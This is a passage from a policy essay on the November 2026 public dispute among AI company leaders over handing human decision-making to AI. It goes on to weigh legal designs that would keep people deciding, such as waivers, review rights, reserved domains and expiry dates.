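In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

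Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people "to have the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his forecast that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, though he also backs technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

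Amodei responded on the day of the Axios report, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which his view was mixed. He accepted that AI's role in building its successors may need limits, and that some deployments may have to slow down while people adapt to job losses. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

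Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it was reasonable to infer that Amodei supported a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

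Amodei and Altman say the same thing about governing. The objection from liberty is weakest there, because the decision doesn't belong to any individual. None of these statements proposes to make individuals keep deciding their own affairs. If anything, self-driving cars raise the opposite problem. Mills reports that supporters of delegation think people should drive far less, if at all, once automated cars are shown to be safer. If a law banned human driving, people who wanted to keep driving could raise the same objection against it, although their driving would endanger others.

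Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described a view in the industry that AI will take over the running of institutions. He said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An anonymous AI developer quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) similarly said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option. One such remark proves little, but someone who goes along with an outcome only because he thinks nobody can stop it hasn't freely chosen it, and a collective rule is meant for people in his position.

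On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to proposing one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want all leading labs to accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, and to loosen them as safeguards improve. They argued that the limits must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it. The rule would restrict how capable AI becomes, not who makes each decision, so the plumber could still use any AI the labs were allowed to build.

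### Milder designs

Lawmakers can leave people more freedom than a full mandate would, but most ways of doing so bring back some of the competitive penalty. The last column below shows how much of that penalty remains for a firm that wants people to decide every case.

| Design | Who may still delegate | Penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can opt out | Any firm | All of it |
| The person affected can waive a human decision | Firms whose customers agree | About 80% if 80% of customers waive |
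| Human review on request | Every firm, until someone asks | 70–99% in the earlier lender example |
| Reserved domains | Everyone outside the domain | None inside it, all of it outside |
| Expiry date | Nobody until the rule lapses | None at first, but some as the date approaches |

An opt-out for firms defeats the purpose, because both firms in the two-firm game would use it. A waiver by the person affected leaves the choice to the right person, but it has the same weakness as the Working Time opt-out if companies can collect signatures in advance. Lawmakers could avoid this by allowing the waiver only once there is a claim to decide. EU law has a similar safeguard in insurance, where an agreement about which country's courts will hear a dispute generally binds a policyholder only if it was made after the dispute arose.

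A right to human review on request gives a human decision to every applicant who wants one, but a lender that has people decide every application is still at a large competitive disadvantage.

Requiring human decisions in only a few domains would leave the plumber free to delegate. Lawmakers could choose decisions, such as dismissals, that seriously affect other people and where the burden of involving a person is small compared with what is at stake. Within those domains, competitors could gain by delegating only if they broke the rule.

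An expiry date gives the unwilling minority a fixed occasion to reopen the question and puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to keep the rule, though it doesn't free anyone immediately. Suppose c starts at 4 and rises by half a point a year. After four years it reaches 6, the full value of human involvement to the willing firms, so a four-year limit would force a vote just as the rule stopped benefiting them. But firms that expected to lose that vote would stop hiring and training people well before it, and some of the penalty would return while the rule was still in force.
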